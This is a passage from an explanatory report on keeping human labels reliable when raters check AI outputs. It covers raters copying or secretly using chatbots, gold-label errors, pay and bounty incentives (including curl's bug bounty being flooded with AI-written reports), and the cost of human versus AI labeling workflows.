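The copiers always agree with each other, so the method rates them as always right. It lowers the careful raters' scores whenever they correctly reject the assistant's answer. A team that dismissed its lowest scorers would therefore lose its two best raters. In the vaccine study, too, raters agreed on GPT-4's labels much more often when the form highlighted them.

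Agreement between raters is still informative on items they label without seeing the assistant's opinion. A team can hide that opinion on a random share of items and calculate agreement, or run Dawid–Skene, on those items alone.

### Raters who secretly use AI

Hiding the assistant doesn't guarantee independent labels, because raters can open a chatbot of their own. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) found as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform using language models to summarize texts.

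For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers in language technology or related fields. Of these, 44% had noticed AI use in written answers they had collected from crowd workers. Most of that group had expected it, but half were unsure how to guard against it. The usual signs were writing style and unusually fast completion.

The survey measures how many researchers noticed AI use, not how many workers used AI. Both studies concern written answers, but a rater who only clicks "accurate" leaves no writing style to examine. Easy gold items may not reveal that she used a chatbot, because the chatbot will get them right. A team should therefore include gold items that careful people get right but popular chatbots get wrong.

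Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs no gold labels. The team first has a language model label the items itself. It then compares how often two raters agree on the same item with how often their labels match on two different items that got the same label from the model:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items with the same model label

Suppose that 80% of the answers the model calls accurate really are. Two raters who copy the model call all of these answers accurate, so their labels match 100% of the time, whether they label the same answer or different ones, and their score is zero. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time give matching labels 82% of the time on the same answer, but only 62% of the time on two different answers. Their score is 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20, because they notice differences between answers that the model's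 label doesn't capture.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real crowdsourced labels, replacing some workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is chance. The figures in parentheses are the 10th percentile across trials.

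| Scoring method | Toxic comments | Comparisons of two AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.65 (0.40) |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.68 (0.41) |
| Agreement adjusted for the model's labels | 0.91 (0.87) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The method's advantage over Dawid–Skene was large on the task closest to rating AI outputs, but the cheaters were simulated and the models are now old. The method works best when the team uses the same model as the cheaters, and the team may not know which model that is. It can also miss raters who form their own opinion and then mix it with the AI's. Some real workers scored below the average cheater, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work more closely, not proof of cheating.

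The same calculation could help when the team provides the assistant. In that case the team knows which label each rater saw and doesn't have to guess which model the rater used.

Behavioral logs can add to the evidence. If a rater spends 20 seconds on every item, whether it has 200 words or 2,000, she probably isn't reading them. But people who want to look busy can leave the page open, and an experienced rater may be fast because she is good.

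### When the gold label is wrong

Errors in gold labels distort the central audit figure more than any other. Suppose a team has 10,000 items with two possible labels, an assistant that is wrong on 12% of them, and gold labels that are wrong on 3%, independently of the assistant. The assistant makes 1,200 real mistakes, of which 1,164 look wrong when compared with the gold labels, but so do 264 of its correct answers. Nearly one in five of the 1,428 apparent mistakes is therefore an error in the gold label, and a perfect rater would score only 82% on those items.

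The team should have another expert recheck the items where the assistant's label differs from the gold label, without knowing which label is which. The expert should also recheck a random sample of the items where the labels agree, because both can contain the same mistake. This is especially likely when someone made the gold labels by correcting the assistant's labels.

Some disagreements have no right answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, suggest giving a small sample to two qualified people who didn't help make the gold labels, with no time limit. If they also miss the gold label, the task itself may be ambiguous. The method separates near misses, such as a 3 instead of a 4 on a five-point scale, from larger errors. If *e* is the model's rate of one type of error and *h* is the rate for these two people, it attributes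 this much of the model's error to the task:

*e* × *h* / (*h* + *e*)

With a rate of 20% for the model and 10% for people, about 7 of the model's 20 percentage points count as ambiguity. The formula is a rough convention. If the model and the experts both err on 20% of items, it still attributes half of the model's errors to the model rather than to ambiguity. A team can learn much the same by asking the two people to explain their labels.

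### After a failed audit

Before blaming a rater for failed items, the team should recheck the gold labels for those items, particularly if the rater's pay depends on the result. If most raters fail on the same items, the cause is more likely to be the instructions or the assistant's display than any one rater. A rater who does well unaided but badly when the assistant is wrong may need a different display more than training in the subject.

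The U.S. Transportation Security Administration responds differently to different screening failures, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the federal audit agency GAO. A screener who misses a weapon that a tester tries to smuggle through a checkpoint must stop that duty immediately and retrain before resuming it. A low monthly score on detecting simulated threats projected onto X-ray images also leads to retraining. A labeling team could likewise move a rater to another type of item while she practices on the type she failed.

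Retraining everyone may not fix a problem that seems to affect the whole workforce. After undercover tests in 2015, the TSA put nearly all its screeners through an eight-hour course. But GAO found that the agency didn't measure how its training affected its overall results. A labeling team can test raters again after training, using new items so that they can't pass from memory.

When a rater fails an audit, the team also has to decide what to do with the labels she has already produced. Those from before the last audit she passed are probably safe to keep for now. If she failed because she copied the assistant, the more recent labels that match its answers are the most suspect. There may be thousands of these, so the team can have someone else relabel a random sample without the assistant, then redo the rest if too many are wrong.

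## Should raters be paid for finding flaws?

A team that can measure its raters' accuracy can also pay them for it. Each way of paying gives raters different incentives to be careful or careless.

| Pay for each | What it encourages | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | Taking as long as an item needs | A careless rater earns as much as a careful one |
| Item | Speed | Copying the assistant's label pays better than checking it |
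| Correct label | Accuracy | If flaws are rare, marking everything "accurate" earns nearly full pay |
| Confirmed flaw | Searching for flaws | Careful work on a sound answer earns nothing, and doubtful flags may pay |

If 5 of 100 answers contain a flaw and a correct label earns $1, a rater who marks everything "accurate" without reading makes $95. A rater who reads everything and catches every flaw makes only $5 more. A team that mainly wants flaws caught therefore has a reason to pay raters directly for finding them.

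### When a flag is worth raising

Suppose the team pays a reward *b* for each flaw that a reviewer confirms and deducts a charge *c* for each false flag. If a rater thinks there is a probability *p* that a flaw is real, flagging it earns her on average

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is positive when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a rater earns $5 for each real flaw she flags and is charged $1 for each false flag, she gains on average by flagging anything she thinks has more than a one in six chance of being a real flaw. Flagging something with a 30% chance earns her 80 cents on average, while flagging something with a 5% chance loses her 70 cents. Without the charge, she gains on average by flagging every answer she isn't certain is sound.

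Those extra flags take up the time of the people who confirm them. Suppose a rater has 200 answers. She correctly estimates that 20 of them each have an 80% chance of being flawed, 40 have a 30% chance and 140 have a 5% chance. Confirming each flag takes ten minutes.

| | Flags | Real flaws | Reviewers' time | Rater's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 reward, $1 charge | 60 | 28 | 10 hours | $108 |
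| $5 reward, no charge | 200 | 35 | 33 hours | $175 |

The last seven flaws take reviewers about 23 hours to find, or 200 minutes each, compared with 21 minutes each for the first 28.

The team can set the charge by working backward from its own costs. If confirming a flag costs *k* and catching a flaw is worth *V*, a flag is worth confirming when the probability *p* that it is correct exceeds *k*/*V*. At $10 per confirmation and $60 per flaw, the threshold is one in six, the same as the $1 charge implies.

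The rule assumes that raters can judge how likely they are to be right, but Agarwal and colleagues found that people are often overconfident. Overconfident raters would flag too much even with the right charge, so they need to see which of their flags reviewers rejected.

### What happened to bug bounties

For years, software projects have paid people for finding flaws. In a bug bounty, outsiders report security holes and the project pays for those it confirms. Curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, launched a bounty program in 2019 and paid roughly $500 for a minor vulnerability and nearly $5,000 for a serious one. Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000.

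The share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities then fell from over 15% to under 5% in 2025, as people sent in plausible but false reports written with AI. Three or four members of the security team spent half an hour or more on each report. Even at the minimum of three people for half an hour, the work needed per real vulnerability rose from about 10 person-hours to more than 30.

Reporters had almost nothing to lose. HackerOne, the platform curl used, lowers the reputation of people whose reports a project rejects, but they can open new accounts. Turso, a database company that closed its own bug bounty in May 2026, estimated that a bad report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to deal with, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*.

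Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate by April, but the share that were real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% to 16%. Almost all the reports still involved AI. Better AI tools could explain the recovery just as well as ending the rewards, because both changes came at about the same time.

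The evidence from other programs is mixed. Google was still paying for reports of product vulnerabilities when its open-source bounty stopped accepting them on October 1, 2026. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) reports that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid." But Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and saw no comparable surge in 2025, so rewards alone don't cause one.

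Too many good reports are also a problem. In May, curl was getting more than one detailed and mostly credible report a day, and Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever before (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The pressure*). A labeling team should therefore limit flags to the number its reviewers can confirm, even if most flags are right.

One project now charges people who want a reward for their reports. Firedancer, software that helps run the Solana cryptocurrency network, held a contest in which 162 people sent in 809 reports containing only 127 distinct findings. At one point, 299 reports were waiting for review. According to BTC-ECHO's *Solana von KI-Meldungen überrollt*, anyone who wants a reward must now destroy one unit of the currency, worth about $100, for each report. In return, the developers temporarily doubled their normal rewards to between $2,000 and $200,000.

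Reporters lose this fee even when they are right, so the break-even probability is *c*/*b* instead of *c*/(*b* + *c*), or 5% at the lowest reward. This is the probability of being both right and first, because duplicate reports also forfeit the fee, as Ng (2026) notes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. If 127 of 809 reports earned $2,000 each, the average report would earn about $314. The fee should therefore deter people who submit dozens of unchecked reports, but not those with a reasonable case.

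Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl because international payments and refunds are a burden and a fee could put off people with genuine findings. A labeling team can avoid the payment problem by deducting the fee from bonuses. It should not deduct anything from hourly wages, so that raters who have a bad day still get paid for their time.

The ERROR program at the University of Bern pays reviewers a fee to check published scientific papers, plus a bonus that depends on the severity of any mistakes they find. Reviewers get the fee even if they find a paper sound, so they have less reason to present a typo as a serious mistake. A bonus based on severity also suits ratings of AI outputs, where finding a dangerous medical claim should earn more than finding a wrong date.

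### Does a bonus make raters check the AI?

Paying for accuracy might also discourage raters from copying the assistant. Jain and colleagues tested this by offering some fact-checking raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. Separate groups worked without help, with search results and evidence, or with evidence, reasoning and verdicts.

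On the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, the bonus made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Unassisted raters scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Raters who saw evidence scored 72.4% with it and 73.3% without it, and those who saw verdicts also did slightly worse with it. The bonus did slow raters down, by about the same amount with every display.

The bonus seemed to help in one case. On sentences the AI had gotten wrong, unassisted raters were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it. The *p*-value was 0.049, which is weak evidence when a study makes this many comparisons. Together, the published estimates imply that raters who saw verdicts did almost exactly as badly on these sentences with the bonus as without it.

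Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In one of their experiments, 114 people looked for the exits of difficult mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted the AI's wrong answers significantly less often in the 50-cent half.

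The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what it might gain them. If the AI is wrong with probability *q*, and checking would lead the rater to the right answer in a share *d* of those cases, checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *d* × *b* > the cost of the effort

where *b* is the bonus for a correct answer. The value of *d* may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Anyone who patiently traces a path through a maze can see whether it crosses a wall. A rater can search for an hour and still misjudge a sentence about algae, and unassisted raters got nearly 40% of the AI's mistakes wrong. A bonus can buy effort, but it can't make the evidence easier to find or understand.

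The form of the bonus probably mattered too. Maze participants earned money for each correct maze, whereas fact-checkers got either the whole bonus or nothing. A fact-checker who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching the 80% target if she stops after six ratings, but only a 16% chance if she does fourteen, which takes about an hour. She may therefore do better by stopping early than by checking more carefully. The maze participants also experienced both rates of pay, which makes 50 cents seem generous. The DeepMind raters had no second rate to compare with, and their instructions already asked them to put quality before quantity. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

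In the maze study, making mistakes easier to see reduced over-reliance more than a larger bonus did. Half the participants saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, which reduced over-reliance by 2.47 units on the statistical model's scale, compared with 0.93 for the larger bonus. In a related experiment, the display marked in blue each place where the path crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. A team with a budget for reducing over-reliance should probably try a better display or checking tool before a bigger bonus.

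### When an AI decides who gets the bonus

Confirming flags is expensive, so a team may want to let an AI decide which ones earn a reward. Bounty platforms already automate part of this work. According to Ng, HackenProof, which handles reports for cryptocurrency projects, said in October 2026 that AI was sorting 70% of its submissions without human help.

People may work differently for an AI judge. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to write captions for 20 photos, with $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. They told half the workers that ChatGPT would grade their captions and the other half that a person would. Workers with the AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). For a given length, both human graders and GPT-4o rated these workers' captions lower in quality, by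 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. These workers were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools such as chatbots, based mainly on how often they pasted text.

GPT-4o graded all the captions for $11.67, while three graduate students cost $6,480. But the experiment tested caption writing, so it can't show whether raters would find fewer flaws if an AI judged their work. It does suggest that raters might write longer but less thoughtful critiques for an AI judge. A team could use AI to screen out duplicates and have people confirm the flags that raters are paid for.

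### Paying for agreement

If a team has no gold labels and can't afford to confirm flags, it can use peer prediction, which pays a rater according to how her labels compare with someone else's. Paying for simple agreement would be a mistake, because two raters who mark everything "accurate" always agree. Peer prediction pays only for agreement beyond chance. One version uses

score = agreement on the same items − agreement across different items

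If half of the answers are accurate, two raters who are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on 82% of shared items. One rater's label for one item matches the other's label for a different item 50% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.32. Raters who mark everything "accurate" match 100% of the time in both comparisons and score zero.

This method fails when both raters can see the same assistant. Suppose the assistant is right 88% of the time and both raters copy it. They agree on every shared item, and their answers to different items match only half the time, so they score 0.50. The table shows what a rater earns in each combination.

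| | Her partner checks | Her partner copies |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| She copies | 0.30 | 0.50 |

When all the other raters check, a rater earns slightly more by checking than by copying. At $1 per point, the difference is less than two cents per item, far too little for several minutes' work. Once most raters copy, anyone who checks loses money.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues proposed an adjusted score for catching raters who use chatbots, and it fixes this problem. Under it, copiers would earn nothing here, and two careful raters would score about 0.14.

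### Who gets credit for the assistant's finds?

A bounty can also reward raters for accepting flaws the assistant has already flagged without checking them. In the earlier example, the assistant flags 20 of 100 answers, 12 of them correctly. With a $5 bounty per confirmed flaw and a $1 penalty per false one, a rater who accepts all 20 flags without reading the answers earns $52. If she spends an hour checking and rejects the eight false flags, she earns $60. The team would have to raise the penalty to $7.50 to make blind acceptance worthless, but then she would lose money on average by reporting her own suspicions unless she was at least 60% sure of them.

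If raters were paid nothing for flaws the assistant finds, they would have no reason to spend time on a critique that might be right, and they might report the same flaw in their own words to collect the reward.

It makes more sense to pay separately for judging critiques and for finding new flaws. The team could pay raters $1 for each of the assistant's critiques they correctly accept or reject, and deduct $1.50 for each one they get wrong. In the example, a rater who accepted all 20 would earn nothing, while one who judged them all correctly would earn $20. The $5 reward and $1 charge would apply only to flaws the assistant had missed.

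An independent-first workflow makes credit easier to assign because raters record flaws before they see the critiques. A rater could still have found a flaw with her own chatbot, though, and asking her whether she did probably won't help. Curl's reporting form required people to say whether they had used AI, but Stenberg said they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a Linux news site.

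The team can instead base the reward on how hard a flaw is to find with AI. IT Brew reports that Google did something similar in April 2026, when it shifted some of its bounties toward flaws that automated tools struggle to find. A labeling team could run a few popular chatbots on each item and pay the full reward only for flaws that none of them mention. This would sometimes underpay a rater who found an easy flaw without AI, but the team wouldn't have to guess how she found it.

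## What does a reliable label cost?

To get labels, a team pays for raters' hours and bonuses, the AI assistant, and checks to measure how often the labels are right. The team can compare workflows by cost per correct label, which is total spending divided by the number of correct labels, or by the cost of reaching a stated accuracy, such as 97%. These two measures can favor different workflows.

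### Cost per correct label

If a team pays for *n* labels, keeps *k* of them, and a share *p* of those it keeps are right, then

cost per correct label = (fixed costs + *n* × cost per label) / (*k* × *p*)

Fixed costs include writing the instructions, setting up the assistant and training the raters. The cost per label covers raters' time, AI fees, audits and adjudication (paying someone to settle disagreements). The formula also includes the cost of discarded labels, because the team pays for all *n* labels but uses only *k*.

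Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and takes 30 minutes to check a chatbot answer, or 20 minutes with an assistant. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out fixed costs and discarded work for now.

| | Alone | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | $50.00 | $33.33 |
| AI fees | – | $1.00 |
| Extra auditing | – | $2.50 |
| Cost per label | $50.00 | $36.83 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% |
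| Cost per correct label | $55.56 | $40.04 |

The assistant has to save her only about a minute and a half per answer to be worth using. At 92% accuracy, an assisted label can cost up to $55.56 × 0.92, or $51.11, before it becomes the more expensive option. Subtracting $3.50 for fees and auditing leaves $47.61, which pays for about 28.6 minutes of her time.

Fixed costs matter more in small projects. If the team spends $20,000 setting up the assistant and training people to use it, the assisted workflow becomes cheaper per correct label only after about 1,400 answers.

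The auditing budget is also small. At $2.50 per label, it pays for an unassisted expert to recheck one answer in 20. If the assistant is wrong on 12% of answers, the team would have to label about 54,000 answers before the rechecks measured its experts' accuracy on the assistant's mistakes to within five percentage points. Seeding 323 errors would give the same precision for about $11,000 in expert time and AI fees, plus the cost of making the seeds.

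### One expensive miss

Cost per correct label counts all mistakes equally. Suppose 5 of 1,000 answers contain a dangerous flaw, and each one that gets through costs the company $50,000, while other mistakes cost it nothing. The expert misses one of the five when she works alone. With the assistant she misses two, because it wrongly approves one that she would have caught.

| For 1,000 answers | Alone | With an assistant |
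|---|---|---|
| Labeling | $50,000 | $36,833 |
| Dangerous flaws missed | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $136,833 |
| Total per correct label | $111 | $149 |

She is still more accurate with the assistant, at 92% against 90%, but the ranking has reversed. One extra miss costing more than $13,167 would cancel the savings on 1,000 answers. A team that checks medical or security advice should therefore estimate the cost of a serious miss before comparing labeling prices.

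### Paying for a stated accuracy

Suppose the team needs labels that are right 97% of the time. No single expert in the example is that accurate, so two experts judge each answer and a third settles any disagreement. On 4% of answers, the assistant misleads every expert who uses it. All other mistakes are independent, and there are only two possible labels.

| Who judges each answer | Cost per label | Accuracy |
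|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | $50 | 90.0% |
| One assisted expert | $37 | 92.0% |
| Two assisted experts, with an assisted tiebreaker | $76 | 95.5% |
| One assisted and one unassisted expert, with an unassisted tiebreaker | $95 | 97.6% |
| Two unassisted experts, with an unassisted tiebreaker | $109 | 97.2% |

The assisted expert has the lowest cost per correct label, but a team made up only of assisted experts can't reach 97%, however large it is, because they are all wrong on the same 4% of answers. The mixed team meets the target for $14 less per label than the unassisted one. Real experts also share some mistakes when they work without AI, so the last two rows are optimistic.

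No published study appears to have compared the full cost of expert review with and without an AI assistant. Published price comparisons are mostly between people and models that replace them. Time measurements cover only part of the cost, and their results conflict. People who checked machine translations spent less than half as long per marked error when an AI had marked likely errors first. In the vaccine study, GPT-4's suggestions made crowd workers 22% to 46% slower, so at an hourly wage each label would have cost more, even before AI fees.

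### Eight cents or a tenth of a cent

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared the cost of human and model labels for training small classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants. The data were comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. Six crowd workers labeled 5,000 comments for $416, including the platform's fee, or 8.3 cents per comment. GPT-5.2 labeled nearly 26,000 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Both labeled whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed those groups negatively.

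The researchers trained four classifiers, each built on a different language model. The table gives each classifier's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for hostile and other comments.

| Training labels | Reported cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4.10 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
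| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

Three of the four classifiers did better with the larger set of AI labels than with human labels, at about a tenth of the reported cost. The fourth, german-bert, did worse.

That ratio leaves out the cost of checking the AI's labels. To check them, Hakimi and colleagues needed a test set of 1,200 comments, each labeled by three or six people, which took 4,350 of the 8,150 human judgments. If every judgment cost the same, the test set cost about $222, and the 3,800 human training labels, each from one person, cost $194 rather than $316. Including the test set, the total is $416 with human training labels and $250 with AI ones. The AI's advantage would grow in a larger project, because the test set wouldn't have to grow with the training data.

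The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more often highly confident when they were wrong. Their confidence was above 90% in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A team that sends only low-confidence cases to people would miss more of the errors from classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels, and finding them another way costs money.

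Eight cents is a poor estimate of the cost of checking a long chatbot answer, because the comments had a median length of 14 words and in the main round the team paid for about ten seconds per judgment.

### When the model is not cheap

The price of an AI label also depends heavily on the model. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) paid about £0.41 (55 cents) per sentence to have three crowd workers label sentences from German restaurant reviews. They estimate that a model on rented or local hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent per sentence, while GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about 36 cents.

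They also trained models on labels from different sources. In the simpler task, the labels listed the aspects of a restaurant, such as the food or the service, that a sentence praised or criticized. In the harder task, the labels also marked the exact words that named each aspect. The table shows F1, multiplied by 100, for the best of these models.

| Source of the training labels | Simpler task | Harder task |
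|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| AI (Gemma 3 27B) | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Expert labels improved the score by less than a point over crowd labels on the simpler task, but by six points on the harder one. Donhauser and colleagues didn't put a price on the expert's time, so the cost of those six points is unknown. The expert spent several hours revising existing labels, changing or removing only 102 of 1,435, and would have needed longer to label everything from scratch.

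### Who is cheaper depends on what counts

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows how much a price can change depending on what the cost is divided by. Annotators read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to a group, a specific person, or anyone of a certain kind, as in "any expert worth their salt." Hartmann recruited 41 crowd workers who said they had English language skills and seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes.

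| | Crowd workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Cost per 100 labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Cost per 100 correct labels | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| Cost per 100 usable labels | $93.33 | $68.75 |

The crowd workers were cheaper than the students per label and per correct label. But Hartmann excluded 23 of them after they had done the work and still had to pay them, which more than doubled the price of a usable label and made the students look cheaper.

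That last comparison is uneven, though. To select the best annotators, Hartmann removed people who did worse than chance on items that required reading the surrounding discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. Only two of the seven students met this standard, but the price for student labels doesn't include discarded work. Under the same rule, 100 usable student labels would cost about $241. A team should decide what makes a label usable before it sees the results, and apply the same rule to everyone it compares.

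The best model in the study, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, more often than all but one of the 73 human annotators. Hartmann gives no price for the model's labels, arguing that AI companies currently charge less than their services cost to run. A price per correct label also leaves out the human annotators' feedback. Many disagreed with the instruction to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, and their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories for future work.

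### What an hour of a rater's time costs

The crowd workers in the TikTok and restaurant studies earned £9 an hour, or about $12, and those in the pronoun study earned £15. *Metric Match* cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Specialist pay can be about 40 times crowd pay, while the AI fee per item is the same no matter who reads the item.

An assistant therefore has to save more of a cheap rater's time to be worth its fee. If *t* is the time a rater needs alone, *w* is her wage, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are her accuracy without and with the assistant, the break-even time is

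*t* × *p*₁ / *p*₀ − (AI fees + extra auditing) / *w*

Suppose the accuracies and the $1 fee stay the same as in the first example, and the team again pays the rater's wage to recheck one answer in 20. An oncologist would break even at 29 minutes per answer. A crowd worker on $12 an hour would have to finish in about 24 minutes to break even, because the $1 fee equals five minutes of her pay.

### Setting the error rate and minimizing the cost

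A team can also choose a maximum error rate and look for the cheapest way to stay under it. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this that divides items among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and people. Every item gets an uncertainty score, which in the main version is one minus the average probability the model gave to each piece of its answer. Items that score below the lower of two thresholds keep the fast model's label, those between the thresholds go to the reasoning model, and the rest go to people.

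To set the thresholds, the team first runs both models on a calibration sample and has people label most of it. HyPAC then

1. estimates the error rate that each pair of thresholds would have produced on the sample;
2. adds a safety margin to each estimate to allow for chance;
3. rejects every pair whose estimate plus margin is above the limit;
4. picks the cheapest of the remaining pairs.

If people label all *m* calibration items and the estimated error rate is *e*, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.645 × √(*e* × (1 − *e*) / *m*). Suppose the limit is 5% and a pair of thresholds gives 12 errors in 400 items, or 3%. The margin is 1.4 points, so the upper estimate is 4.4% and the pair passes. With 3 errors in 100 items, the estimated rate is also 3%, but the margin is 2.8 points, so the upper estimate is 5.8% and the pair fails. A team with a small calibration sample therefore has to send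 more items to people.

HyPAC saved 46% to 86% of the cost of human labels on five sets of mathematics, logic, coding and general-knowledge questions, with average error rates of 3.3% to 4.5%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it saved 78.5%, compared with 70.9% for a similar method that used only the fast model and people.

These savings are measured in tokens, not wages. Zeng and colleagues counted each human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer the models were allowed to write. At real wages, a model's answer costs very little compared with a human label, so the percentage saved would be close to the percentage of items that people don't have to label. A team paying $50 per human label would have little reason to use the weaker model, since running the reasoning model on every item would add almost nothing to the bill.

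The reported savings also leave out the calibration sample. If a team has 2,000 items and people label 400 of them to set the thresholds, a saving of 78.5% on the other 1,600 is only 63% overall.

HyPAC's guarantee assumes that human labels are always right and that new items resemble the calibration sample. It only limits how often the finished labels differ from the ones people would have given. If the experts are wrong on 10% of items, labels that differ from theirs on 5% could be wrong on 5% to 15%. When the AI is more accurate than people, as it was in much of the evidence on rating, sending more items to people could add errors.

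### Setting the budget and letting a critic spend it

Some teams know how much human time they have but not how accurate the resulting labels will be. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these teams use an AI critic to choose which labels people should correct. One model labels every item. The critic, which can be the same model or another one, estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people relabel the items with the highest estimates until the time runs out. Critics usually did best when they were a different model from the one that produced the labels.

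The researchers tested this on six classification tasks with images, text or both, using GPT-4o as both labeler and critic. They then trained a small model on the resulting labels and compared it with one trained only on human labels.

| Task | Share of items people corrected | Accuracy, AI labels only | Accuracy, ACT | Accuracy, human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 11.5% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
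| Fashion (clothing) | 21.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Cars (car models) | 9.6% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 87.9% |
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 60.7% | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| VQA-RAD (questions about medical images) | 30.2% | 61.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |

On every task except Fashion, ACT used 66% to 90% fewer human labels and came within two points of training on human labels alone. That reduction excludes the fees for running GPT-4o twice on every item, once to label it and once to criticize the label.

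How a team picks items to correct greatly affects the trained model's accuracy. An earlier method picks items at random, with suspicious ones more likely to be chosen, and during training gives extra weight to corrected items that had little chance of selection. With a small budget, those weights become very large and a few items dominate the training. On the Cars dataset, this produced a model with 11.5% accuracy. Always choosing the most suspicious items avoids the problem and is simpler.

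ACT also assumes that people's corrections are right. It had an advantage in the tests because Lin and colleagues set each budget equal to GPT-4o's error rate, which they knew from the datasets' existing labels. A new project with unlabeled items would have to estimate that rate from a sample of gold labels.

The accuracy of the labels also differs from the accuracy of a model trained on them, and it matters more when the labels are for testing. Suppose a model labels 10,000 items and gets 1,200 wrong, and the team can afford 1,200 reviews at $50 each. If 60% of the labels the critic picks are wrong, people fix 720 errors and 480 remain, so 95.2% of the labels are right. The reviews cost $60,000, while having people label everything would cost $500,000. But the team can't calculate the 95.2% from the reviews, because all the remaining errors are among the 8,800 labels nobody checked. Checking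 a random 300 of those would cost another $15,000 and would measure their error rate to within about 2.6 percentage points.
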